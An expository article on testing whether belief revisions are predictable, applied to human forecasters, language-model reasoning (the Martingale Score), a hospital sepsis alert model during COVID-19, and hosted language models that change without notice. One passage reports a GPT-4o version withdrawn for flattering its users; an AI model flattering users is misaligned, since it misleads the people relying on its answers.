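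Revisions on a single question are sometimes enough to show that a forecaster breaks the rule. Augenblick and Rabin show that a rational belief that starts at 50% will have total movement above about 2.07 less than 5% of the time. Six swings between 20% and 80% exceed that threshold, because each adds 0.36. Too little movement on a single question can't show that a forecaster is irrational, because a rational person who received very little news at each step would also move very little.

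With many questions, the natural measure is the ratio of average movement to average uncertainty reduction, which should be 1. Augenblick and Rabin calculated it for three sets of forecasts:

| Forecasts | Events | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3,408 volunteers forecasting world politics, 2011–2014 | 291 | 1.20 |
| Fangraphs, an algorithm that updates the odds during baseball games | 11,753 | 0.93 |
| Prices on Betfair, a betting exchange, for sports events | 286,257 | 1.05 |

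The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% too much. This was partly a stable personal trait. Among volunteers who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. Such a test also works on automated systems. Augenblick and Rabin concluded, with very high statistical confidence, that the Fangraphs algorithm's probabilities moved slightly too little, without having to judge whether any particular probability was right for the state of the game.

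Errors can cancel in these averages. The Betfair ratio is close to 1, but prices overreacted early in events and underreacted later. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Someone who receives both kinds of evidence could therefore pass the test on average.

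A revision test can also find faults that a calibration check misses. For example, a forecaster might receive a series of clues, each pointing to the right answer 75% of the time, and base each forecast on the latest clue alone. Her forecasts are always 75% or 25%, and they are perfectly calibrated. But when she says 75%, her next forecast will be 56% on average. This expected fall of 19 points shows that she ignores the earlier clues.

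### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied the idea to language models that reason in writing before they answer. They fit a straight line to many pairs of beliefs:

change in belief = M × prior belief + constant + error

The slope M, called the Martingale Score, should be zero. With M = 0.1, if one answer starts 20 points higher than another, the gap widens by 2 points on average. He et al. call this entrenchment: beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to beliefs that start low, whatever the arguments are. A negative score means the gaps narrow, as they do when someone overreacts to new evidence.

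This is close to Augenblick and Rabin's test. If the prior beliefs average 50%, excess movement equals −2M times the variance of those beliefs, so an entrenched model's beliefs move too little. But because the equation includes a constant, a model that raised every probability by ten points would score zero, even though its revisions would be predictable.

He and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. The tasks were:

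- questions about future events from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket;
- contested opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue against them;
- decisions on whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews.

The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. They were given no special instruction, told to be critical of their first opinion, or told to argue only for it. A separate model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and assigned a probability after each step.

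With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, task and instruction had a positive score. The average scores were 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. Each score is a slope per reasoning step, so the effect can compound. If a slope of 0.1 held for five steps, an initial gap of 10 points would grow to about 16.

The instructions help check the score, because a model that argues only for its first opinion should score as entrenched. Forecasting fit this expectation, with an average over the six models of 0.018 with the critical instruction, 0.031 with no instruction and 0.062 with the one-sided instruction. But the three negative scores all came from the one-sided instruction on paper decisions, and over all tasks the three averages were nearly equal (0.072, 0.075 and 0.082). Debate removed most of the effect on forecasting, where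 12 of 18 scores were slightly negative and none differed significantly from zero.

On forecasting questions, He and colleagues could also compare the score with the outcomes. Combinations with a score further from zero had worse Brier scores. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything gets a Brier score of 0.25. Combinations with a score near zero did slightly better than this, and those around 0.04 did worse. The relation persisted after controls for model, task, instruction and reasoning method. He and colleagues take it as evidence that entrenchment causes errors, but a correlation between combinations does not establish this, since a weaker model may both know less and reason in a more one-sided way. They could not show a relation for paper decisions, and suspect that the acceptance decisions were too noisy to serve as correct answers.

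The score also did not single out a version of GPT-4o known to flatter its users, which OpenAI released and then withdrew in April 2025. He and colleagues tested it before the withdrawal, with somewhat different prompts. It scored 0.016 on forecasting and 0.070 on contested opinions, and a later version scored 0.002 and 0.067. A flattering model responds to what the user wants, so a test of how the model reasons alone may not detect the flattery.

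The models in these experiments had all the information from the start and received no new evidence. An ideal reasoner would see the implications of that information immediately and would never revise. A limited reasoner may learn something by thinking, but if it can foresee where its thinking will lead, it should start from there. A positive slope is therefore a fault in the sequence of stated beliefs. The reasoning may still be useful, since He and colleagues found a small tendency for beliefs to move towards the correct answer.

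### Noise in the stated beliefs

All these tests assume that we can observe beliefs exactly. If the readings contain random noise, even a perfect reasoner will seem to overreact. Suppose a model's belief stays at 60%, but a judge first reads it as 70%. The second reading will probably be lower, because the same 10-point error is unlikely to recur. Readings tend to fall after a high one and rise after a low one, which makes the slope negative.

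Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, work out the size of this artefact. Write the observed belief as the true belief plus noise with variance s², independent at each reading. The noise in the first reading enters the prior belief with a plus sign and the change with a minus sign, so it adds −s² to their covariance. It also adds s² to the variance of the prior belief. If V is the variance of the true beliefs, a perfect reasoner has

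slope = −s² / (V + s²)

If V = 0.04 and s² = 0.01 (standard deviations of 20 and 10 percentage points), the slope is −0.01/0.05 = −0.2. This is about five times the size of the average forecasting score in the study by He and colleagues, and it has the opposite sign.

Repeated elicitation fixes this. Ask for the prior belief twice, and use the second reading in place of the first in the covariance:

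corrected slope = covariance(change, second reading) / covariance(first reading, second reading)

The second reading has its own noise, which is unrelated to the noise in the change. For a perfect reasoner, the numerator is therefore zero and the denominator is 0.04, the variance of the true beliefs, so the slope is 0. We can also use the two readings to calculate the noise variance, which is the variance of either reading (0.05) minus their covariance (0.04), or 0.01. Simply averaging several readings is less effective. With four, the noise variance falls to 0.0025, but the slope is still −0.06.

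If no second reading was collected, the belief from the previous step can be used instead, as long as the errors at different steps are independent. Akke and colleagues tested this on 300 simulated runs of a perfect reasoner with added noise. The ordinary slope was −0.035, and the corrected slope was 0.002, with a confidence interval that included zero. They report that Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model from Anthropic, found the problem in the published tests while looking for bugs, but its proposed fix did not fully remove the error.

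Noise also adds 2s² to belief movement at each revision, as Augenblick and Rabin had already shown. With s² = 0.01, twelve revisions add 0.24. A belief that starts at 50% should have a total movement of 0.25 by the time the answer is known, so the noise would nearly double it. Augenblick and Rabin calculated that noise could explain their volunteers' 20% excess only if it had a standard deviation of about 13 points for beliefs near 50%, which they thought implausible. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) reports that movement in a survey of Americans' wage expectations was 518% of uncertainty reduction. Their simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain a number that large.

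The noise can come from the judge or from the model. If the judge misreads a stable belief, the model is not at fault. But if the model would give 50% one minute and 70% the next with no new information, the fluctuation is a defect in the model, and Augenblick and Rabin argue that the test should detect it. Repeated elicitation can separate the two sources. Having the judge reread the same text measures the judge's noise, while asking the model again measures the noise from both together.

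Independent noise lowers the slope, so it cannot have produced the positive scores that He and colleagues found, but it may have hidden part of the effect. If a tenth of the variance in their readings were independent noise, a true slope of 0.15 would be measured as 0.035. However, their judge scored all the steps of an argument in one pass, so its errors were probably similar from step to step and would then mostly cancel in the changes. The judge also had to give its own assessment of the question after each step, so some of the slope may reflect how GPT-4o responds to one-sided arguments, and repeating the measurements would not remove that part.

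### Language models that receive new data

Akke and colleagues studied models that do receive evidence. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched databases of past experiments for the best chemical reaction, protein or material. In each of ten rounds, a model chose three to ten experiments and saw their results. A judge read the model's reasoning and estimated the probability the model assigned to each ingredient or setting being part of the best combination. As a second measure, the researchers inferred the model's beliefs from the experiments it chose.

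After the correction for noise, the slope was negative and movement was excessive in every round, so the models overreacted to new results. Beliefs changed about three times as much after the first results as in later rounds. The overreaction appeared in both measures of belief, and it was similar when the prompts replaced the chemicals with cars, animals and trees, which left the models no prior knowledge to use. The correction for excess movement is, if anything, too strong. It estimates noise from how much successive changes reverse each other, so it also counts real overreaction as noise when the model later reverses it.

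Language models do not consistently revise their beliefs too little or too much. They became entrenched when they reasoned without new evidence, but overreacted to a few noisy results, as people do with weak evidence. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the presence of new data may not fully explain the difference. Whatever the explanation, a score from one setting is a poor guide to another.

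### Language models that answer repeatedly

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, did not need a judge. They gave multiple-choice questions to two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, and asked for a long series of answers to each question. Each model saw its earlier answers, and the researchers could calculate its exact probability for each option at every step. A model's own answers contain no new facts about the question, so the average probabilities should not change along the series.

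The model's probabilities changed over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues found two ways to reduce this early movement without using the correct answers. One was to begin the series with a few "seed" answers, which the model had given independently to the plain question. The other was to train the model so that its early probabilities matched its later ones.

The accuracy of the settled beliefs is the most instructive result. For Llama-3.1-8B, the percentages of correct answers were:

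| Questions | Asked once, directly | Long series, no seeds | Long series, five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyMMLU (general knowledge) | 61.2 | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| AI2-ARC (school science) | 80.5 | 62.6 | 80.7 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 78.0 | 50.0 | 78.0 |

Without seeds, the model's beliefs converged to a stable set that was much less accurate than its first response to the plain question. Greater stability did not always improve calibration either. On CommonsenseQA, using five seeds made the beliefs move less, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.13 to 0.20. Kim and colleagues note that their method stabilises a model's beliefs whether or not they are correct.

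### Which forecast is wrong

When revisions are predictable, at least one of the two forecasts, earlier or later, did not fully use what the forecaster knew, but the test does not show which. Nordhaus's economic forecasters were slow to absorb news, so the later forecast was probably the better one, and readers could gain by anticipating it. If a language model's probability rises predictably from 70% to 76% as the model responds to its own arguments, the 76% may be the mistake, in which case adopting it early would make the forecast worse.

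The inference also requires many comparable cases. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, forecasters gave each clue somewhat too little weight. The movement test detected this 13% of the time with ten questions and 63% with a hundred. A test of whether successive revisions correlate, like Nordhaus's, detected it 8% and 14% of the time. The cases must also be reasonably independent. In a recession, forecasters may cut their predictions for fifty countries several months in a row, and the revisions will look predictable in hindsight even though they all reflect a single surprise. Augenblick and Rabin allowed for this by treating revisions about the same event as related when they calculated their margins of error.

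Unpredictable revisions are much weaker evidence, because there are many ways to be wrong without making predictable changes. Someone who ignores a whole class of evidence still passes, since her beliefs match those of a rational person who never saw it. The movement test cannot detect any error in a revision that starts from exactly 50%, because 2p − 1 is then zero, so it would miss a forecaster who went from 50% to 75% every time, whatever the news. The test also rarely detects a mistaken starting belief. When simulated forecasters began at 60% instead of the correct 50% and updated properly from there, it detected the error only 6% of the time, even with a hundred questions. Averaging the revisions detected it 52% of the time.

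The extreme case is a forecaster who says 50% about everything and never revises. His movement and uncertainty reduction are both zero, as they would be if he always said 90%. Counting the outcome as a final revision would expose the 90% forecaster if only half of the events happened, because his beliefs would fall by 40 points on average. The 50% forecaster would still satisfy the rule exactly on every question, even if he knew nothing about any of them, because his final revision always has a movement of 0.25 and removes an uncertainty of 0.25.

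## A hospital sepsis alert during the first months of COVID-19

Testing whether revisions are predictable requires a series of forecasts for each event. Hospitals often monitor something simpler, such as the share of patients that a model flags. In spring 2020, this share more than doubled for a widely used American model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The reference prediction here is the model's own alert rate from a few weeks earlier. Nobody has established whether the model had also become less accurate.

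Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with electronic records, makes the Epic Sepsis Model. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, meant to be the percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. According to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the university's hospital alerts staff when the score reaches 6, and many other hospitals use a threshold of 5 or 6.

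Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, collected sepsis model scores from four health systems between 3 November 2019 and 25 April 2020. They used an alert threshold of 6 at every hospital, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals' timelines by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case. The table gives daily averages for some weeks.

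| Week starting (days from first case) | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −56 | 10,302 | 881 | 9% |
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35% while the number of alerts rose by 43%. The alert rate went up at most of the larger hospitals, but the smaller ones varied more.

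At the University of Michigan, nurses reported more alerts than they could handle. The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, calls the alerts "spurious" and attributes them to dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. It says that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The letter gives no figures on accuracy. One of its authors, Karandeep Singh, chaired the committee that turned the model off. He was also an author of the 24-hospital study, published four months later, which says more cautiously that dataset shift could have caused the increase in alerts. That study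 lists as a limitation that the researchers did not evaluate the model's accuracy.

### Why the alerts may have increased

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations to make room for COVID-19 patients. Routine surgery patients are less likely to trigger a sepsis alert, so their absence raises the alert rate even if the model and the remaining patients stay the same. But this explains only part of the increase. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 daily alerts would have come from the remaining 6,634 patients, a rate of 14%. The actual rate was 21%, so at least 410 alerts a day need another explanation.

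The timing also suggests more than one cause. In the second week after the first case, hospitals had already begun to empty, but the number of alerts was normal. Between the weeks starting on days 14 and 35, the number of patients fell by only 5%, while alerts rose by 44%.

Those additional alerts may have been justified. Wong and colleagues note that more than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave went to intensive care or died, and the model should give sicker patients higher scores. Alternatively, the model may have given COVID-19 patients high scores because they had fevers, although they were no more likely than before to have the bacterial infections that the hospital's sepsis procedures were meant to treat.

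A change in how doctors order tests could also raise the scores. In a supplement to their letter, Finlayson and colleagues cite a study in which the timing of the order mattered more to a predictive model than the result did for up to 86% of laboratory tests. If a hospital starts ordering the same set of tests for every new patient, a model that relies on such orders may overestimate the patients' risk. An update by the supplier could raise the scores too.

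The alert rate alone doesn't show how many alerts are justified. Suppose the model raised 90 alerts per 1,000 patients before the pandemic and 210 during it, and 12% of the earlier alerts, or about 11, were correct. If patients became sicker and the model remained as precise, about 25 of the 210 alerts were correct. If the model only added false alarms, about 11 were correct and its precision fell to 5%.

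A hospital could learn more by comparing alert rates among similar patients over time. If the rate for patients without COVID-19 on general medical wards stayed the same, a change in the mix of patients would more likely explain the overall rise. Doctors would have to review a sample of COVID-19 patients' records to find out whether the alerts for those patients were correct.

Even that requires deciding what counts as correct. Viruses can also cause sepsis, so some COVID-19 patients had the condition the model predicts. Wong and colleagues point out that the alerts might still have been unhelpful, because many hospitals built their response around bacterial sepsis. Recorded diagnoses also depend on billing codes. Finlayson and colleagues describe how changes to the American codes doubled the recorded cases of non-severe sepsis almost overnight and nearly tripled the severe ones. A model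 could therefore seem to miss many more cases although patients were no sicker.

The hospital could pause the alerts without first determining the cause, because nurses can respond to only a limited number per shift, and too many alerts are disruptive even if they are accurate.

The steady alert rate before the pandemic did not show that the model worked. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, summarises a check of the same model against the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Its area under the curve (AUROC), the chance that it ranks a random patient with sepsis above one without, was 0.63, where guessing would score 0.5. Hospitals had been using the model routinely without knowing this. A doctor who sees alerts one patient at a time would struggle to notice these error rates, and a chart of the number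 of alerts would not have shown them.

### Measuring the change

To calculate the population stability index, the measure of shifting scores that is common in finance, an analyst divides the scores into bands, often ten, and compares the share of cases in each band now (p) with the share in a reference period (q):

index = sum over bands of (p − q) × ln(p/q)

Each term is positive or zero, because p − q and ln(p/q) have the same sign. By custom, analysts treat an index below 0.1 as a sign of stability, between 0.1 and 0.2 as a reason to watch, and above 0.2 as a reason to act. Some use 0.25 instead of 0.2 as the threshold for action.

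Suppose that alerts rise from 10% to 20% of patients. With two bands, alert and no alert, the index is

(0.20 − 0.10) × ln(0.20/0.10) + (0.80 − 0.90) × ln(0.80/0.90) = 0.069 + 0.012 = 0.081

So the alert rate can double without the index reaching even the lower threshold. The actual rise in the 24 hospitals, from 9.4% to 20.5%, gives an index of 0.10, and the 23% rate two weeks later gives 0.14. An analyst using the customary thresholds would have kept monitoring the model, whereas Michigan turned the alerts off. Splitting the same scores into more bands can only increase the index, so with ten bands it might have crossed the upper threshold, but the published counts don't allow that calculation.

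The index also doesn't account for the number of patients. With 10,000 in each period, a rise from 10% to 20% is far too large to be chance. But if a ward uses ten bands to compare two groups of 100 patients from the same population, the index will average about 0.18 by chance alone. The usual thresholds are therefore too high for a large hospital system and too low for a small ward.

Control charts, which come from factory quality control, account for normal variation. The simplest kind plots a number every week and raises an alarm when it is more than three standard deviations from its usual average. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the alert rate in the 24 hospitals averaged 9.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.43 percentage points, so the upper limit would be 10.3%. The rate exceeded this limit in the week starting on day 7, at 10.6%. The population stability index for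 that week is only 0.003.

Emptying hospitals would have caused this first alarm, since the number of alerts was still normal. A chart of the number of alerts would have had a limit of about 1,047 a day. The count stayed just below that in the week starting on day 14 and far exceeded it a week later, around the time Michigan paused its alerts. These limits show that a control chart can be much more sensitive than the index, although it still doesn't identify the cause. They were set in hindsight, however, and eight weeks is a short baseline.

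A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart instead adds up the weekly excesses over the expected value and signals when the total passes a limit. It can detect a small, lasting rise that never crosses the three-standard-deviation line.

Error-based drift detectors compare a model's predictions with the actual outcomes. A typical one records the lowest error rate the model has reached and signals when the current rate exceeds it by about three standard deviations. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) describes a more elaborate detector by its own researchers, which compares predicted probabilities with outcomes as they arrive and also selects the data for updating the model. This detector was highly accurate in tests on simulated data. Error-based detectors can find a loss of accuracy even when the scores look normal, but only after the outcomes are known.

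These outcomes can show whether a rise in alerts is a fault. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied to patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case than it had originally and raised seven more false alarms. The resulting increase of about six alerts per 100 patients was therefore a fault.

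*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) examines how well a hospital can monitor a model without using patient outcomes. The researchers trained a model to predict deaths among 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their monitor statistically tested whether the distribution of the model's outputs for the latest 14 days differed from that for earlier data. It found a shift in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19. The test found no shift when the researchers treated the pandemic as a single period, so the length of the comparison period affected the result.

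Some of the shifts they found coincided with lower accuracy. When one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. But two hospitals' switch to a more sensitive heart test, which seems equally serious, produced no detectable shift. The researchers also report that retraining after each detected shift raised the AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving the model alone. That is hard to believe, because the original model would have had to do little better than guessing even if the retrained one had been nearly perfect.

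### When a successful model looks faulty

A sepsis alert is supposed to change what happens to the patient, so the patient's outcome is a poor guide to whether the alert was accurate. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) contrast predictions that affect outcomes with weather forecasts, which have no effect on the weather.

Suppose that a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% risk of sepsis, and that 30 of them would develop it under the usual care. The hospital treats all 100 early, which prevents 15 cases, and the other 15 patients develop sepsis. The model's predictions were correct for the usual care, but comparing them with the outcomes makes the model appear to overstate the risk by a factor of two.

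The hospital may then retrain the model on the new records, in which patients like these have a 15% risk. If the hospital treats patients early only when their predicted risk is above 20%, it will no longer treat these patients early, and 30 of the next 100 will develop sepsis. The old and new models' predictions would differ by 15 points, but the new prediction is the wrong one for doctors who want to know a patient's risk without extra treatment.

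Lenert, Matheny and Walsh argued in 2019 that the more a model and the treatment it prompts improve outcomes, the faster the model will seem to deteriorate, and that refitting it may not be the best response.

*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (Vaid et al., 2023) estimated the size of the effect. The study used records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate what would happen if doctors followed a model's advice to varying degrees, with treatments of varying effectiveness. It set each model to catch 90% of cases and measured its specificity, the share of patients without the outcome that the model correctly left unflagged.

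- A model of mortality lost 9% to 39% of specificity after one retraining on records that its own use had changed.
- A mortality model developed after the hospital had begun to use a different model, for kidney injury, lost 8% to 15%.
- When both models went into use together, each reduced the effective accuracy of the other by 1% to 28%.

The last two results mean that a hospital can worsen a model's performance without retraining it, by introducing another model that changes how doctors treat the same patients. These results come from simulations, and the researchers stress that hospitals rarely know in advance how often doctors will follow a model or how well the treatment will work. They found no updating method that worked in every setting.

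Feedback can also make a harmful model look accurate. In an example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a hospital offers a scarce form of life support only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for patients who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't receive the treatment, and they die. After retraining on these deaths, the model predicts a 0% chance for the next such patients. Its predictions match both the outcomes and its past forecasts, but some of these patients might have lived with treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) shows mathematically when a model can harm patients while still ranking them well. It also shows that worse ranking after a model goes into use can be a sign that the model is helping.

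### Separating the model's accuracy from the effect of treatment

The most direct remedy is to withhold the model's output for randomly chosen patients and measure its accuracy on them. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) argue in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that this becomes ethically difficult once doctors rely on the model, because patients whose alerts are withheld may receive worse care.

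Hospitals can instead randomise whole wards or sites to measure whether patients do better with the model, which matters more than whether its predictions come true. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) cites a trial of this kind in which an early warning system based on nurses' records reduced deaths by 35.6%, according to preliminary results. Simple before-and-after comparisons can't separate a model's effect from other trends in care. Trials are expensive, but Balcarcel and colleagues also warn that by the time one finishes, patients and treatments may have changed enough to make the model outdated.

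Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that uses ordinary records. They estimate how much the model changed the overall rate of the outcome, by multiplying the effect of the treatment by the increase in its use. (If the effect differs between the patients treated before and after the model's introduction, they calculate the two products separately and subtract.) Then

true precision = observed precision − (change in outcome rate ÷ share of patients flagged)

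If the 100 treated patients are the only ones flagged among 1,000, treatment lowered the overall sepsis rate by 15 in 1,000, or 0.015. The observed precision is 0.15 and the share flagged is 0.10, so the true precision is 0.15 + 0.015/0.10 = 0.30, which matches the original prediction.

In their simulations, treating an additional 16% of patients made the model's observed precision wrong by about 65% and its observed sensitivity by about 40%, although the model had not changed. The correction recovered the true values, but it requires a good estimate of the treatment's effect, which is hard to get without a trial because doctors treat sicker patients more often. It also assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts. If so, its negative predictions are easier to check, because patients without an alert receive the care they would have received anyway, and the hospital can count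 how many of them develop sepsis.

Lenert and colleagues, and Balcarcel and colleagues, recommend including treatment in the model, so that it predicts a patient's risk under each treatment option. In the example, it would predict a 30% risk without early treatment and 15% with it, and both predictions could be right. Such models need detailed data, ideally from randomised trials. Vaid and colleagues suggest the more modest step of recording when a model has influenced a patient's care. Without such a record, a developer who retrains the model years later can't tell which outcomes the alerts helped to change.

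### Monitoring in 2025 and 2026

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked how hospitals and companies detect changes in the inputs and outputs of AI medical devices, and what prompts them to investigate further. The request set no requirements. The FDA noted that the usual methods, retrospective tests and fixed benchmarks, are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions. In August 2026 it asked for comments on monitoring devices that use generative AI. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that guidance on AI is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

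Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that the FDA has authorised over 1,600 AI devices, but that regulators have had no central way to track how they perform in use. The agency has now awarded a contract to build one. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (2024) explains that European Union medical device law makes the manufacturer responsible for monitoring. Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, writes that Britain, the EU and the United States all moved more of their oversight from approval to real-world use during 2026, but that patients will benefit only if somebody enforces and pays for the monitoring.

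Medical device rules may not cover every model that hospitals use. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that Epic's sepsis model did not need FDA review before 170 hospitals and other care providers adopted it, and that nobody had to report its failures to a central body.

Much of the work therefore falls to hospitals. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (2025) analyses national surveys of American hospitals. Among those that used machine learning, the share that evaluated the accuracy of all or most of their models rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, and the share that checked for bias, here usually meaning group disparities, rose from 45% to 56.9%. In 2024, only 58.1% evaluated or monitored models after putting them into use. *A framework for safe, ethical, and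 trustworthy AI deployment*, a 2026 review, reports that most of these had no continuous detection of drift.

Finlayson and colleagues recommend that each hospital set up a committee to oversee its models and give doctors and nurses an easy way to report odd behaviour. They also suggest running a new model at first without showing its output to staff. Its predictions then cannot affect treatment, so the hospital can compare them with outcomes the model has not influenced.

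## Hosted language models that change without notice

People who use a hosted language model often don't know when they are getting a new version, whereas a hospital that runs its own sepsis model can record when it installs one. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers. Users send text to an internet address, called an endpoint, and get text back. The provider can retrain the model, store its parameters less precisely to save money (quantisation), rewrite the hidden instructions that precede every conversation (the system prompt) or move to different chips, all without changing the address or the model's name.

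Users can store the answers to a fixed set of prompts and send the same prompts again later. Some of the extra sepsis alerts came from changed inputs, but here the inputs are identical, so a lasting difference in the answers must come from a change in the model or the system that runs it. The difference doesn't show whether the answers got worse, and the best-known early study of this kind led to a dispute over whether they had.

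### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one task, the models had to think step by step and decide whether a number was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that, in the study's first version, GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of 500 primes in March and 2.4% in June.

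The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They gave the same models 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. The March version typically listed the divisors to try, then gave an answer without trying them. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but that the study hadn't shown a loss of ability. Models acquire their abilities in pre-training, which is long and expensive and which developers don't repeat. The cheaper fine-tuning that follows affects how they respond.

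Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their test. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the June version classified 99.7% of all the numbers as composite. The two tests used different sets of composites, which could explain why this result seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's reply. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit, which leaves only about one in twenty of the composites in that range. If the March version still identified about 98% of the primes, it must have classified about 70% of the random composites correctly, presumably those with an obvious factor.

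So the March version had some skill at easy cases when it wrote out its reasoning. The June version's answers averaged 3.9 characters, compared with 638 in March, and telling it to think step by step no longer improved its accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behaviour can affect users much as a loss of ability would, because prompts that used to work may stop working. In the first version of the study, the June GPT-4 did worse at programming partly because it added text around its code, which is harmless to a person who copies the code but breaks a program that runs the answer automatically.

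Chen and colleagues also measured divergence, the share of questions on which two versions of the same model gave different final answers. One task was to count the "happy numbers" in an interval, which are numbers that eventually lead to 1 if you keep replacing them with the sum of their squared digits. The two versions of GPT-4 disagreed on 67.6% of the questions, and the two versions of GPT-3.5 disagreed on 77.2%. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 30.6% to 48.2%. Someone without the correct answers would have seen similar divergence for both models and could not have told which one had improved.

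### Comparing samples of text

OpenAI offered the March and June versions under separate labels, so users could tell them apart. Detecting an unannounced change requires statistics, because a language model's answers vary even when nothing has changed. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking it at random according to probabilities it calculates for every token in its vocabulary. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always pick the most probable token. Even then the answers can vary, because servers process users' requests in batches and batch size slightly affects the arithmetic.

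Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore test whether two collections of answers could come from the same distribution:

1. The tester chooses about 25 prompts, such as snippets of Wikipedia articles, and asks for continuations of up to 50 tokens.
2. The tester collects about ten answers per prompt from the endpoint and ten from a reference. The reference can be the same endpoint at an earlier date or, if the developer has published the model's parameters, a copy that the tester runs.
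3. For any two answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which they have the same token.
4. It averages these counts over pairs within the reference sample, pairs within the new sample, and mixed pairs. The distance is the sum of the first two averages minus twice the third.
5. The program shuffles all the answers, splits them into two random groups and recalculates the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If only eight of the random splits give a distance as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.008.

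For example, if answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average and answers from different sources match at 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. Richardson and colleagues used a similar calculation for weather ensembles.

With a 5% false alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantised and watermarked models. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written.) The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

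In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models whose parameters Meta had published. Eleven differed significantly from Meta's versions. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

The test did much worse in another evaluation. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that it detected quantised versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and often barely more than the 5% expected by chance. The distance between two instances of the same model could also be large, even at a reputable provider.

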